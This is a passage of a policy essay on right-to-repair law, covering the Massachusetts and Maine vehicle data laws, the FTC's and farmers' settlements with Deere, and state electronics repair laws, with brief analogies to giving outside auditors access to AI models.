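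Tommy Hickey, who directs the coalition behind the ballot measure, said car owners could now be "the gatekeepers of their own repair information". According to WBUR's *Mass. judge dismisses final 'right to repair' law challenges*, the Alliance said some features could not be separated from a vehicle's proper functioning, so carmakers might stop selling certain models in Massachusetts. Seyfarth's lawyers also noticed a gap in the remedy. The law compensates people whom a carmaker has "denied access", and a court might decide that a shop was not denied access if it can get the same data by plugging a tool into the port.

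The Alliance appealed to the US Court of Appeals for the First Circuit, which heard the case on February 3, 2026. Bigelow (2026) describes the hearing in *First Circuit Appears Skeptical About Aspects of Mass. Data Law*. The Alliance argued that the law effectively banned access controls because it allowed them only through a system that did not exist. It also argued that disabling telematics was not real compliance, since it required carmakers to leave the connected-car market. One judge called this "a very good point" and was "troubled" by the result. Other judges pointed out that carmakers could still sell cars in Massachusetts, though without a technology that NHTSA considers important to safety.

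The panel suggested mediation that would include carmakers and independent repairers, so that engineers could look for a technical solution. The attorney general refused on February 25. The office said it had no power to amend the statute and that mediation would be "unproductive and dilatory", according to *Automotive Right to Repair Proceeds Cautiously While Awaiting First Circuit Decision* (Bigelow and Wilson, 2026). The refusal is understandable after five years of litigation. But a ruling on preemption will only decide whether the law stands, and someone will still have to design the platform and find a body to run the authorization system.

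The First Circuit had not ruled by August 24, 2026, and no decision appears to have followed by early December.

### Maine and Congress

Maine's voters approved a similar law in 2023, and its drafters had evidently learned from Massachusetts. The law required the state's attorney general to designate the independent body and named international technical standards to guide its work. It also called for an "owner-authorized" platform instead of an "open access" one, avoiding the phrase that had caused much of the argument in Massachusetts.

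Maine still lacked the body its law required when carmakers' obligations took effect in January 2025. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation sued that month. Its *Challenges to Maine Data Law* argues that carmakers could not comply without the body. The court paused the case while a working group and then the legislature tried to fix the law. In January 2026 Governor Janet Mills vetoed a bill that would have substantially changed it.

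In April 2026 Mills signed a different bill, LD 2211. It largely keeps the duty to share telematics data and clarifies that independents must get the same data as authorized dealers. It also gives carmakers until September 1, 2027 to provide the platform and creates a Motor Vehicle Right to Repair Commission to oversee compliance. The commission gives Maine a permanent public body to deal with disputes, which Massachusetts lacks. The litigation continues, and on August 14 the Alliance told the court it would file an amended complaint by October 2.

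A national law could settle the preemption question, since Congress can set both the duty to share data and the security conditions. The REPAIR Act, introduced in February 2025, would have required carmakers to give owners and the people they choose the same data as dealers, including telematics for cars that transmit data wirelessly. Carmakers would have had to provide it by the same method, at the same cost and at the same time, which would have ended the dealers' head start.

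In May 2026 the House Energy and Commerce Committee removed the telematics provisions and placed the rest in a larger vehicle bill, the Motor Vehicle Modernization Act. The amended version would turn the industry's voluntary agreements into law, bind carmakers that never signed them, and let the FTC enforce them. Independents in every state would gain a legal right to the diagnostic and repair information that dealers have. But the bill would do little about data that goes to the carmaker's servers first. Congress had not passed it by late August.

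### Vetting the mechanic

Carmakers and independent repairers had already found a way to share one kind of dangerous information, that needed to reset anti-theft systems. The 2013 Massachusetts statute names a vetting system for this information, the "secure data release model" of the National Automotive Service Task Force (NASTF), a nonprofit that includes carmakers, repairers and locksmiths.

NASTF keeps a registry of vehicle security professionals. A locksmith or technician applies as an individual, passes a criminal background check and shows that the business is genuine and insured. When a customer needs a replacement key, for example, the technician checks the customer's identity and right to the car and records both on a form. The technician then logs in to the carmaker's website with the registry credentials and requests the key code or reset information for that vehicle's identification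 number. The registry ties the request to the technician, so investigators can identify who made it if the car is later stolen. NASTF can suspend or revoke a registration, which disables the credentials.

The European Union has a similar scheme called SERMI (security-related repair and maintenance information). It covers what a mechanic needs to work on features that prevent theft or help recover a stolen car. An accredited inspection body checks the repair business and separately checks each employee who will use the information, including for a criminal record. A trust center then issues the employee a digital certificate. A carmaker's system checks this certificate with the trust center before releasing any information, which leaves an electronic trail back to the employee. The approval lasts five years unless the inspection body withdraws it sooner, in which case the trust center cancels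 the certificate and every carmaker's system will reject it.

Under SERMI, a carmaker doesn't decide which competing repairers deserve access. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice upheld the same principle for ordinary diagnosis, ruling that carmakers could not add their own conditions to those in EU law. Fiat Chrysler's secure gateway had blocked independent repairers from sending commands through the port unless they registered, logged in and connected to the company's server. Wiens and colleagues want American lawmakers to move in the same direction and stop carmakers from requiring secure gateways for regular repairs.

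Honda had objected in the EPA's proceedings that a carmaker would have no recourse against an outsider who misused anti-theft information. Vetting answers this objection well, because a registered technician is identifiable, has an insured business and can lose the credential. Technicians also request information about one car at a time, which limits the damage a dishonest one can do before someone notices.

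A background check is a much weaker answer to the threat NHTSA described in 2023. It can establish that a mechanic is probably honest, but it doesn't stop someone who steals that mechanic's password or protect the registry's own computers. NHTSA was concerned about what anyone could do to many cars from a distance, so the access itself has to be limited. The Massachusetts law does this by requiring the owner's permission and setting an end date for the shop's access. Carmakers could add other limits, such as refusing remote commands while a car is moving or requiring the mechanic to be beside the car before sending one. Remote reading is less dangerous, so a shop could receive a fault code over the cellular network but still have to wait for the car to arrive before sending any commands. That would preserve the early warning that the Bluetooth compromise gave up, though it would not remove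 the privacy risk of sending the data to more people.

For AI, the corresponding distinction is between examining a model and taking a copy of it. When a vetted auditor studies activations on the developer's own computers, the developer can revoke access the next day if something goes wrong, but revoking access does not recover weights that have already been copied elsewhere.

Extending vetting from keys to all repairs would also be a much bigger job, because NASTF and SERMI handle only a small class of sensitive tasks, while the body in the Massachusetts law would have to authorize access to the diagnostic systems of every make sold in the state. It would need funding from someone other than the carmakers and much stronger security than a registry of locksmiths. The carmakers' fear of a single point of attack is more persuasive here than as an argument for leaving everything on their own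 servers. The body could reduce the danger by certifying people and tools while each carmaker kept its own technical keys, so that a break-in at the body would not by itself unlock every car. But carmakers would then have to honor the certificates automatically, because if they could review each one, they would regain the power to authorize repairs that Massachusetts voters had tried to take away.

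## Farm equipment: from voluntary promises to a court order

Car mechanics got access to repair information largely through statutes, while farmers had to rely mostly on manufacturers' promises. For years, Deere decided for itself whether it had kept its promises. That changed with a federal lawsuit in 2025 and two settlements in 2026, one of which contains the most detailed equal-access rule in any of the repair fights.

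### The reduced tool and the promises

Deere developed its dealers' repair tool in about 1999 but did not offer farmers the reduced version until 2017. Even then, farmers needed a dealer for any repair that involved reprogramming a control unit, and such repairs are common. In the 12 months to June 2023, technicians reprogrammed Deere's farm equipment 1.8 million times worldwide, according to the FTC's complaint.

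The plaintiffs say dealers resisted even the reduced version of the tool. Deere had sold one for construction and forestry machines since about 2006 but held it back from farmers because, according to a company document, dealers opposed it "for fear of losing service revenue". When the farm version came out, dealers did little to promote it, and in May 2022 Deere started selling it directly on its website. One Deere employee expected the price to put off nearly all customers, "but then we can't be accused of not making it available". The plaintiffs picked these quotations from Deere's files, and no trial has tested them.

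In 2018 the Association of Equipment Manufacturers, a trade group to which Deere belongs, committed its members to providing the information and tools owners need for repairs. In 2023 Deere signed a memorandum of understanding with the American Farm Bureau Federation, a national farmers' organization, promising "timely availability, on Fair and Reasonable terms" of tools, software and documentation. Deere then maintained the memorandum required only the reduced tool. Farmers who disagreed had little recourse because Deere's memorandums had few or no enforcement mechanisms, according to 404 Media's *Farmers Finally Get a John Deere Right to Repair Agreement*.

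A 2023 Colorado law made no immediate difference either. It requires makers of farm equipment to give owners and independent repairers software and repair tools, but when the FTC sued, Deere was still offering the same reduced tool in Colorado as everywhere else. The plaintiffs also allege that Deere cited the tool and the memorandum to prevent similar laws in other states. Some farmers hacked their own tractors instead, which a copyright exemption permits for repairs.

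### The monopoly case

The FTC began investigating Deere in 2022, after the National Farmers Union and state farmers' unions filed a complaint, according to Neeley's *Court denies Deere on right-to-repair suit dismissal*. The agency sued the company on January 15, 2025, five days before Donald Trump returned to office. Illinois and Minnesota joined the suit at once, and Arizona, Michigan and Wisconsin followed in February.

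Deere sells machines and parts to dealers and generally leaves tractor repairs to them, so the plaintiffs had to explain how Deere could monopolize a service it didn't sell. They argued that only Deere knows enough about its own software to make a tool that can handle every repair, so it has the whole market for such tools. By choosing who gets the tool, Deere also chooses who can do "restricted repairs", the plaintiffs' term for repairs that are impossible without it. Dealers do all of these. They also get other repair work, because farmers often can't tell in advance whether a fault will need a dealer.

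Deere profits when dealers do the repairs, because they fit Deere's own parts almost exclusively, while farmers and independent repairers use more of the cheaper generic ones. A consultant who later became a Deere executive summed up the strategy as "win the service and you win the parts".

In theory, competition between tractor makers should limit this, since farmers could avoid brands with expensive repairs. The plaintiffs replied that a new large tractor or combine costs hundreds of thousands of dollars and can last 20 years or longer, and that no buyer can predict what repairs it will need. Even Deere said it could not easily identify which trouble codes require a dealer. One of its witnesses estimated that the analysis would take 16 hours of engineers' time for each model, plus work by other departments. In a 1992 case against Kodak, the Supreme Court held that repairs to one company's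 products can form a separate market if buyers cannot work out the lifetime cost in advance.

Two of the FTC's five commissioners voted against suing. One of them, Andrew Ferguson, explained why in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025). He favored right-to-repair laws, but thought that filing days before the inauguration looked partisan and that the evidence was too weak to be confident of winning. He also said the suit would interrupt settlement talks that might bring farmers relief sooner. Deere had announced the day before that it would let customers and independent repairers reprogram controllers it had made. That somewhat supports Ferguson's point about the talks, although Deere had by then been under investigation for more than two years and may have acted because of it.

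Deere called the lawsuit baseless. It argued that it could not monopolize repair services because it did not directly provide them (Raza, 2026, *John Deere owners will get the right to repair their own equipment*). Judge Iain Johnston rejected that argument on June 9, 2025. He asked whether Deere had the power to control prices or exclude competition, regardless of who did the repairs (Paul, Weiss, *FTC Settles Right to Repair Monopolization Case Against Deere*). The plaintiffs also did not have to fit their theory into a recognized category of antitrust violation, such as a refusal to deal. At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiffs' allegations are true, so the ruling let the theory proceed without deciding whether Deere had broken the law.

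The plaintiffs also attacked Deere's public reasons for restricting the tool: the environment, safety and intellectual property. They quoted a dealer who called environmental compliance "the magic bullet to kill Right to Repair Legislation". They said Deere's employees knew of EPA guidance that owners and independent repairers should get any emissions repair tools that dealers have. The plaintiffs added that Deere already enabled independent repair in other countries.

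An outside auditor would find it hard to use this monopoly theory against an AI developer. Independent repairers compete with Deere's dealers for paying customers, whereas developers do not usually sell audits of their own models.

In the summer of 2025, while the case continued, Deere released the product it had announced, now called Operations Center PRO Service, which can reprogram control units. It costs $195 a year per machine, according to USAgNet's *John Deere Gets Access to Competitor Data in FTC Case*, so an owner with 16 machines or fewer pays less than the $3,160 Deere had charged for the first year of the reduced tool.

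### The $99 million settlement with farmers

Farmers had brought their own antitrust suits in 2022, and the courts combined them into a single class action before Judge Johnston. In April 2026 Deere agreed to pay $99 million and to provide repair tools for 10 years, without a finding of wrongdoing. The class covers well over 200,000 farmers who have paid Deere's dealers for repairs since January 10, 2018.

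The farmers' expert had estimated that they were overcharged by $190 million to $387.3 million. The settlement fund should exceed $100 million by the time it is distributed, so the farmers' lawyers put the recovery at 26 to 53 percent of the overcharges, compared with 5 to 15 percent in a typical antitrust settlement. They also warned that farmers could lose at trial or on appeal and get nothing, since the regional appeals court had not yet settled how to define the market in a case about repairs for a single brand (Neeley, 2026, *Deere Settles Repair Lawsuit for $99M*).

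Jared Wilson, who farms 3,100 acres of corn and soybeans in Missouri, had been a lead plaintiff, but he says the lawyers removed him after he opposed the deal. In an objection described in Neeley (2026), *Farmer Fights Deere's $99M Settlement*, he calculated that legal fees and other costs could reduce the fund to about $48 million, or roughly $240 to $395 per claimant. The lower figure matches a fund split among 200,000 farmers, and fewer claims would mean larger payments. Wilson said either amount would probably not cover one dealer service call.

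His larger complaint was that the damages left out lost crops. He once waited four days for a part he couldn't install himself because it required reprogramming. In dry weather his ripe soybean pods popped open, and he lost nearly $30,000 worth of crops. An overcharge estimate measures what farmers paid for repairs, so it excludes this kind of loss, even though harvest delays may be the most costly effect of depending on a dealer.

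Wilson also objected that Deere would not have to release a new tool to independent repairers until more than half of its dealer locations had it. The FTC later accepted the same threshold.

On April 10, Judge Johnston asked whether the farmers' deal had made the FTC's case unnecessary (Koenig, *'What're We Doing Here?' Judge Asks FTC After Deere Deal*, 2026). The FTC continued the case and reached its own settlement on July 8. Nathan Proctor of US PIRG, who co-wrote *Closing Shop*, considered it "much better" than the farmers' deal. Deere and the farmers' lawyers have since agreed to read the two settlements as covering the same repair resources, according to Western Ag Network's *John Deere $99 Million Right-to-Repair Settlement Moves Toward Approval* (2026). Farmers in the class should therefore benefit from the FTC's broader language.

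The payments are still in dispute. Wilson asked the court to suspend the deadlines after checking records from his farm and 12 others in six states. He says the records lacked some repair invoices, duplicated others and charged some repairs to farmers who had already sold the machine. Martin (2026), in *Farmer Seeks Delay in John Deere Settlement Deadlines*, reported that the court would hold a preliminary hearing on December 4, also the deadline for objections. Unless the court changes the schedule, claims are due on December 31, and Judge Johnston will consider final approval on January 19, 2027.

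### What the FTC order requires

The FTC, the five states and Deere jointly wrote the *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2026) and filed it in the federal court for northern Illinois. Deere neither admits nor denies the allegations. The order covers all of Deere's farm equipment that relies on digital electronics, including future models, but not its construction and forestry machines, which a separate lawsuit covers.

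An appendix to the order lists 27 functions that owners and independent repairers must be able to perform. These include reading and clearing trouble codes, running tests, calibrating equipment, and replacing and reprogramming control units, so owners and repairers will no longer need a dealer for parts pairing. They must also be able to reset an immobilizer for a repair, restart a machine after its emissions system has cut its power, and search Deere's manuals and database of solutions, including with any AI search features. The order also covers any other function a machine needs to work fully to factory specifications, so regulators don't have to foresee every function a repair might need.

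The court order requires Deere to provide repair resources "equivalent to those Deere then makes available to Deere Dealers". The word "then" means that when dealers get more, everyone else must too. But if Deere withdrew one of the 27 functions from dealers, a strict reading would not require it to keep providing that function to farmers. Deere may also keep sales, record-keeping and cost-estimation software for dealers alone.

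**Price.** Deere can sell, license or rent out the tools on "fair and reasonable terms". Seven factors determine what is fair:

- what dealers pay for similar items, after discounts and rebates
- what the item costs Deere to prepare, maintain and distribute
- what other makers of farm equipment charge
- what owners and independent repairers can afford
- how Deere distributes the item
- how much people use it
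- inflation

The order sets no maximum price and doesn't rank the factors. Some of them may conflict, since a price that matches other manufacturers' could still be too high for a small repair shop. Other manufacturers may also have the same reasons as Deere to keep prices high. Ferguson, by then the FTC's chairman, stressed affordability in *Statement of Chairman Andrew N. Ferguson* (2026), because repair shops can't use a tool they can't afford. Deere has to report the price and terms of every license it sells and explain how it used the factors to set them. In 2003, the EPA likewise required carmakers to justify their prices instead of capping them.

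Deere must release a new repair tool to owners and independent repairers once more than 50 percent of its US dealer locations have access to it. Ferguson reasoned that a tool used this widely is past the trial stage and likely to affect competition. But Deere's dealers had 1,557 locations in the United States and Canada in March 2023, so hundreds of them could have a new tool before anyone else did. The threshold also applies to updates of existing tools. If Deere sends an update to every dealer at once, it must release it to everyone else immediately, but a gradual rollout would give the first dealers to receive it an advantage.

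The order covers a new tool only if it does essentially the same job as an existing one or a machine needs it to work fully. A new kind of tool that only made repairs faster might fall outside both categories. If such a tool passed the 50 percent mark and Deere had no plans to offer an equivalent to everyone, Deere would still have to report it to the FTC within 10 days and justify withholding it, so the FTC would not have to discover the tool on its own.

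Deere must instruct its dealers, who had been reluctant, to promote the tools and sell them to anyone who asks. It must also tell them not to retaliate against farmers who do their own repairs, for instance by refusing them service or financing. The dealers are not parties to the order. They may use "reasonable business judgment" about what it costs to serve a customer who lives far away or has poor credit, so retaliation could be hard to prove.

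Deere must report on its compliance 30 days after the judge enters the order, then every 60 days until it has released all the functions, and also once a year for 10 years. The reports must include complaints about access and retaliation, and enough documents for officials to judge compliance. On five days' written notice, the FTC or the states can enter Deere's facilities, copy relevant records at the company's expense, and interview its employees. The 2023 memorandum with the Farm Bureau gave farmers no comparable way to check Deere's claims.

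If Deere violates the order, the FTC and the states can ask the court to hold it in contempt. They need to show only that a violation is more likely than not, a lower standard than courts usually apply in civil contempt cases. The order runs for 10 years, and the court can extend it if Deere violates it. The plaintiffs also have four years after it expires to act on earlier violations, which makes it riskier for Deere to stop complying near the end. Wilson had objected to the same 10-year term in the farmers' deal because Deere's machines last for decades.

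Farmers cannot enforce the FTC's order themselves. Someone who is refused a tool has to complain to Deere, the FTC or one of the states, whereas under the Massachusetts telematics law a car owner can sue for at least $10,000 per denial.

### What Deere can still withhold

The definition of a "Repair Tool" excludes "information not distributed outside of Deere". The company therefore does not have to release, as a new tool, a test procedure or an analysis of a recurring fault that its engineers never share with dealers. Deere must share the solutions its helpdesk publishes, but not the exchanges with dealers that led to them. Owners get access to a customer contact center that can answer software questions and direct them to published solutions. The appendix doesn't mention the dealers' direct route to Deere's engineers, so the parties may argue over whether a contact center is equivalent.

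This exclusion is tolerable for tractor repair, because dealers can fix the machines with what Deere sends them. An order with the same wording against an AI developer would exclude most of what an auditor needs, because unreleased models, internal test results and the most detailed logs normally stay inside the company.

A second gap involves engines that another manufacturer, called "Company A" in the public version of the order, supplies for a limited number of Deere's models. Deere cannot release certain functions for those engines, such as reprogramming their control units, until the supplier approves. Deere must make "reasonable best efforts" to get that approval and release the functions within 90 days of getting it, but the supplier has no deadline and is not bound by the order. Ferguson's statement that Deere would release all the remaining functions by the end of 2026 does not account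 for this.

The order is also inconsistent about which functions depend on the supplier's approval. Its definition of the approval includes viewing trouble codes and sampling fluids, while its schedule lists running tests and replacing engines instead. Both refer to items in the appendix by letter, and each letter in the definition is one earlier than its counterpart in the schedule. This looks like a numbering mistake, but Deere and the FTC may still have to settle which list applies.

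Deere may also ask for more time if it has good cause, and the access provisions do not require it to act inconsistently with any law, regulation or government "guidance". Deere could use the word "guidance" to bring back the environmental arguments that the plaintiffs had called a pretext. Those arguments would be weaker now because the order requires Deere to let owners reset an emissions shutdown after a repair.

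*Deere Settlement Is a Win for the Right to Repair* (Lipton, 2026) reports that some advocates welcomed the settlement but asked why the Trump administration had not gone to trial. A trial would have delayed access to the tools, and the FTC might have lost. But a win could have established that withholding a repair tool in this way is illegal, and plaintiffs could then have cited it against other manufacturers. The settlement binds only Deere, and the June 2025 ruling is the case's closest thing to a precedent.

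### Where the order stands in December 2026

Judge Johnston does not appear to have signed the order by early December 2026. The copy filed in July has a blank signature line, and the FTC still listed the case as pending in late July. The FTC noted when it announced the settlement that such an order has the force of law only once a judge signs it.

Deere has agreed to comply while it waits for the judge to enter the order. But the 10-year term, the first compliance report, the notices to customers and a $1 million payment toward the states' costs all depend on the date of entry. Until then, farmers are again relying on Deere's promise, though this one is in a court filing and the lawsuit remains open.

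The main release dates are fixed, so they don't depend on the signature.

| Due | What Deere must release |
|---|---|
| Date of the order | Every function without a later deadline, including reprogramming for most machines and the database solutions for repairs that require it |
| August 1, 2026 | Reprogramming for certain air seeders and planters, some of them dating back to 2004 |
| December 31, 2026 | The rest of the solutions database, offline repairs, fluid sampling, notices of product improvements, and Machine Health Insights, a service that sends information about a machine's condition in near real time |
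| 90 days after Company A approves | Certain functions for that company's engines |

The National Agricultural Law Center dates the order to July 8, when the parties filed it. The December deadline had not yet arrived as of December 5, and neither Deere nor the FTC appears to have announced an extension. Offline repair matters most to farmers who work without a phone signal, and until it is available they may need a connection to reprogram a part in the field. Deere doesn't have to publish its compliance reports, so farmers may not know whether it has met the deadline until they try to use the new functions.

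So far, few farmers use PRO Service. About a year after its release it had roughly a thousand daily users, according to a Wired article quoted in Tsai (2026), *John Deere Right-to-Repair Settlement*, while Americans own at least 1.8 million pieces of Deere farm equipment. Daily use understates the tool's reach, because a farmer needs it only when something breaks. But Wired's reporter found that Deere was struggling to make customers aware of it. The order would require Deere to write to everyone who had bought its farm equipment, parts or service in the previous three years, but those letters are due only after the judge signs it.

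## Electronics repair laws: exemptions, paired parts and enforcement

Deere's settlement binds one company, but state legislatures have tried to bind whole industries with repair laws for phones, laptops and other electronics. All fifty states have considered repair bills and eight have passed them, according to Techdirt's *Colorado Sees First Lawsuit Under ‘Right To Repair’ Law* (2026), which includes Massachusetts and its car law in the count. As of September 2026, none of the eight states' laws had been enforced.

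Many of the bills started from a model written by the Repair Association, a coalition of repair businesses and consumer groups. Golubock (2024), in *Fixing Right-to-Repair Law*, finds two duties in most of them. Manufacturers must supply owners and independent repairers with the documents, parts and tools a repair requires, on fair and reasonable terms. If a device has a security lock, they must also supply what a repairer needs to disable it and turn it back on afterward. New York and Texas left out the second duty.

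Legislators also exempted whole categories of products. Colorado exempted game consoles because manufacturers feared piracy, according to Ubergizmo (2024), and New York and California have similar exclusions. The Oregon Legislature's *SB 1596* (2024) exempts electric toothbrushes. The Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 2963* exempts makers of cars or farm equipment that comply with a memorandum of understanding or another recognized industry agreement. Such a memorandum had covered Deere's customers for two years when the FTC sued the company.

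| State | Devices covered | Some of the exclusions |
|---|---|---|
| New York | Electronics made after July 1, 2023 | Equipment sold only to businesses or governments, home appliances, cars, medical devices |
| Minnesota | Electronics, including business and data center equipment | "Critical infrastructure" equipment |
| Oregon | Consumer electronics: phones dating from July 2021 or later, other devices from July 2015 | Game consoles, medical devices, heating and cooling equipment, solar power systems |
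| Colorado | Electronics first sold since July 2021, including business equipment | Game consoles, cars, most medical devices, some safety and construction equipment |
| Texas | Consumer electronics with a wholesale price of at least $50, first sold from September 2026 | Game consoles, large home appliances, medical devices, equipment for critical infrastructure |

California's law took effect in July 2024, along with Minnesota's, and Washington's in January 2026, according to the consultancy H2 Compliance.

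An equal-access rule also needs a group of insiders whose access outsiders should match, but some manufacturers do every repair themselves and have no authorized shops. Texas only requires a manufacturer to share what its authorized shops get, so such a company can withhold its tools and manuals. Oregon closed this gap by treating a manufacturer without authorized shops as its own authorized service provider, which makes whatever its technicians use the standard. AI developers are in the same position as these manufacturers. Under the Texas wording, an auditor could be entitled to nothing. Oregon's wording would compare the auditor's access with that of the developer's own staff.

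### New York's law before and after the governor

In June 2022 the New York legislature passed the Digital Fair Repair Act by 145 votes to 1 in the Assembly and 59 to 4 in the Senate. To get it passed, its sponsors had already dropped home appliances, police radios and farm equipment from the bill. Patricia Fahy, the Assembly sponsor, thought covering small electronics would help consumers most. The bill's opponents then turned to Governor Kathy Hochul, who did not sign it until late December, according to The Markup's *How Big Tech Rewrote the Nation’s First Cellphone Repair Law* (2023).

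TechNet, a trade association whose members include Apple, Google, Samsung and HP, met with Hochul frequently in those six months. TechNet, Apple and IBM all asked for a veto. When none came, TechNet sent the governor an edited version of the bill. Its main changes were these:

- The law would apply only to future products, so it would not help people repair what they already owned.
- Products sold only under business or government contracts would be excluded.
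- Manufacturers could sell an assembly, such as a battery already attached to other components, if selling the part alone might create a "safety risk".
- Manufacturers would no longer have to help owners and repair shops reset security locks.
- Printed circuit boards would be excluded, on the grounds that counterfeiters could use them to copy devices.

Hochul's office showed the edits to repair advocates, and the edits eventually reached FTC staff. One staff member warned that manufacturers could easily abuse the rule on assemblies by selling individual batteries to their authorized shops and only the bundled assembly to everyone else. The staff member also wrote that without the duty to reset locks, New Yorkers might get a "hollow right to repair", since a phone with a new part could stay locked. Hochul signed a bill containing all of these changes, many of them word for word.

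A repair advocacy group gave the documents to the press, and Fahy's legislative director confirmed that they were authentic. The documents show whose draft Hochul used but not why she accepted it. TechNet's Chris Gilrein said the legislature's version "presented unacceptable risks to consumer data privacy and safety" and that the edits dealt with the worst of them. Those risks could explain the change on security locks, but not the exclusion of equipment that consumers never buy. Todd Bone, whose company maintains data center equipment for corporations and the federal government, said the law offered his business "nothing" because of this exclusion.

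Jessa Jones, who runs an independent repair shop near Rochester, complained that the signed version lets manufacturers release repair tools that work only with their own spare parts, and lets them control how repairers use those parts.

### How software ties a part to a device

Suppose a shop takes a working screen from a discarded phone and fits it to another phone of the same model. The screen carries a chip with a unique identifier. When the phone starts, its software compares this identifier with the original screen's, which was recorded at the factory. Because the two don't match, the software may turn off a feature, reduce the screen's performance or warn the owner about an unknown part. To fix this, someone has to run the manufacturer's pairing tool, which records the new identifier in the phone. If the tool must first get approval from the manufacturer's server, the manufacturer can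 refuse any part it did not sell.

Texas requires manufacturers to supply software that pairs parts, but it also lets them demand remote authorization before an independent repairer uses a part or tool. A repair shop there can therefore have a legal right to the software and still need the manufacturer's permission to finish the job.

Oregon was the first state to restrict parts pairing, according to Consumer Reports' *Oregon Governor signs landmark right to repair bill into law*. Manufacturers may still number their parts and read the numbers. But on devices first made and sold after January 1, 2025, they may not use pairing to block a working replacement part, even one they have not approved. They also may not use it to reduce the device's performance, or to show misleading warnings about unidentified parts that the owner cannot immediately dismiss. Device software may still limit a battery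 that overheats.

Colorado prohibits much the same effects on devices first sold after January 1, 2026, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Right to Repair Digital Electronic Equipment* (2024). It allows manufacturers to use pairing for recording and displaying a device's repair history, and for standalone biometric components that verify a user's identity. The biometric exception is sensible, because someone who could swap in a rigged fingerprint reader might be able to unlock the phone.

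Both states restrict the effects of pairing and not the technique, so manufacturers can keep its harmless uses. But a warning that a screen is "not verified" may be true, and manufacturers and repairers could argue for years about whether it is misleading. Manufacturers can also keep the restrictions on older models, so most owners will benefit only when they next buy a phone.

The law professor Aaron Perzanowski told Communications of the ACM that states can't overcome federal copyright barriers. A state can penalize a manufacturer that ignores its duty to supply a pairing tool, but only federal law, through the exemptions to Section 1201, can excuse an owner who breaks the manufacturer's lock.

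### The manufacturers' case

The National Association of Manufacturers' *Manufacturers Support Repair Access* argues that its members already provide manuals, diagnostic tools and self-repair programs, and that many bills presented as right-to-repair would create a right to modify products. An owner with access to the software could disable a safety feature or alter engine controls that keep a machine within federal rules. Diagnostic tools can also expose users' data, and the association says one compromised unit could expose a whole system. It objects to disclosing source code and technical data to competitors, and wants Congress to replace state laws with a single federal standard.

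State repair laws already put some limits on what manufacturers must provide. Texas defines repair as restoring a device to full working order, excludes changes to what the device was meant to do, and doesn't require manufacturers to supply anything for the purpose of modifying it. Neither Texas nor Colorado requires them to hand over source code. Oregon protects trade secrets except where a repair requires them. Manufacturers still can't know what a customer will do with a tool, so the line between repair and modification is harder to enforce than to write into law. But that is a reason to limit what the tool can do, for instance by having it restore only factory settings, rather than to withhold it.

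The FTC found that manufacturers had little evidence for their safety and security claims. This does not prove that independent repair is safe, but manufacturers are well placed to collect evidence of accidents and break-ins that followed independent repairs, and after years of lobbying on the point they should have been able to produce more.

Their security argument nearly succeeded in Colorado in 2026. A bill there would have exempted information technology equipment intended for use in critical infrastructure. IBM and Cisco supported it, according to KUNC's *State lawmakers stand up for Colorado's landmark right to repair consumer protections* (2026). Representative Anthony Hartsook, a Republican, argued that America's adversaries use repair knowledge to reverse engineer systems and find ways into them. The bill passed the Senate on April 16, but a House committee postponed it indefinitely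 on April 27, according to FastDemocracy's *Exempt Critical Infrastructure from Right to Repair* (2026).

Opponents concentrated on the definition of critical infrastructure. Consumer Reports (2026) told senators that it was too broad, and iFixit's *A New Colorado Bill Could Blow a Hole in the Nation’s Strongest* pointed out that the bill named no set of products. The bill borrowed a federal definition that covers systems and assets vital to the country, which describes where equipment is used rather than what it is. The same model of router may serve a dentist's office and a power station, and a manufacturer could say it intended the router for both. Hartsook's concern also applies only partly to repair laws, since a foreign government can buy the router and take it apart without such a law. Texas nevertheless uses the same federal definition in its own exemption.

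An exemption worded this way would weaken a law on access to AI even more, because a developer could plausibly describe any of its leading models as vital to national security. Lawmakers could avoid this by exempting developers only from having to let others copy the weights.

### Who can act on a violation

Oregon's law took effect in January 2025, but its penalties apply only to violations from July 1, 2027 onward. Even then, the attorney general can act only in response to a consumer's complaint, so complaints from repair shops may not count. The maximum penalty is $1,000 for each day a violation continues. A large phone maker might therefore prefer to withhold a tool for a full year and risk a $365,000 penalty rather than comply.

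Texas gives manufacturers more ways to avoid liability. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, and must first give a company 30 days' written notice. The attorney general cannot sue a company that corrects the violation in that time and states that it intends no further violations. A manufacturer can also refund the original buyer's purchase price instead of supplying parts, which resolves the dispute but does not prevent the waste. Because the law covers only products first sold from September 2026 and gives manufacturers a year from the first sale to comply, no manufacturer can miss a deadline before September 2027.

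Colorado treats a violation as a deceptive trade practice that can carry civil penalties, according to a fiscal note from the Colorado General Assembly (2024). The state's first lawsuits came from Acme Revival, a private company that connects customers with electronics repair technicians. It sued three manufacturers separately: Toast, which makes restaurant payment systems; Owl Labs, which makes meeting cameras; and Blackmagic Design, which makes digital camera equipment. Acme says it has had hundreds of requests to repair Toast devices, with faults such as dead batteries, damaged touchscreens and broken card readers. It alleges that it could not complete some of the repairs because Toast failed or refused to provide what they required. Techdirt describes similar claims against the other two companies.

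Acme probably could not have brought the Toast case in New York or Texas. Restaurants buy payment terminals, so New York's exclusion of business equipment would likely cover them. The Texas law applies only to equipment sold to consumers and rules out private lawsuits. A repair company that loses hundreds of repair jobs has a much stronger reason to sue than someone with one broken phone. Both states have made it hard for such a company to use their laws.

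### Europe's duty to repair

The European Union puts the main duty on the manufacturer. Under a directive that member states had to apply from July 31, 2026, the maker of a covered product must repair it when a consumer asks, within a reasonable time and either free or for a reasonable price. The manufacturer may refuse if repair is impossible, but not merely because it is expensive or because someone else has worked on the product (Council of the European Union, 2024). Consumers may still go to any repairer they like, and manufacturers that sell spare parts for these products must charge a price that "does not deter repair".

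The European Commission's *Directive on repair of goods* lists refrigerators and smartphones among the covered products. The list includes only goods for which other EU laws already set repairability standards. It therefore excludes coffee machines, toasters and headphones, as European Consumer Centre Germany's *Repair, don’t throw away* notes.

The directive also restricts parts pairing, though less firmly than Oregon does. Manufacturers may not use contracts, hardware or software to impede repair, and may not stop independent repairers from using second-hand, compatible or 3D-printed parts that comply with the law. But they may impede repair for "legitimate and objective" reasons, including protecting intellectual property. Most pairing relies on proprietary software, so courts will have to decide how far this exception limits the ban.

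Requiring the manufacturer to make repairs works for a broken refrigerator because the owner can tell whether it is cold again. Requiring an AI developer to examine and fix its own models would work less well, because people outside the company would still need some way to check the result.

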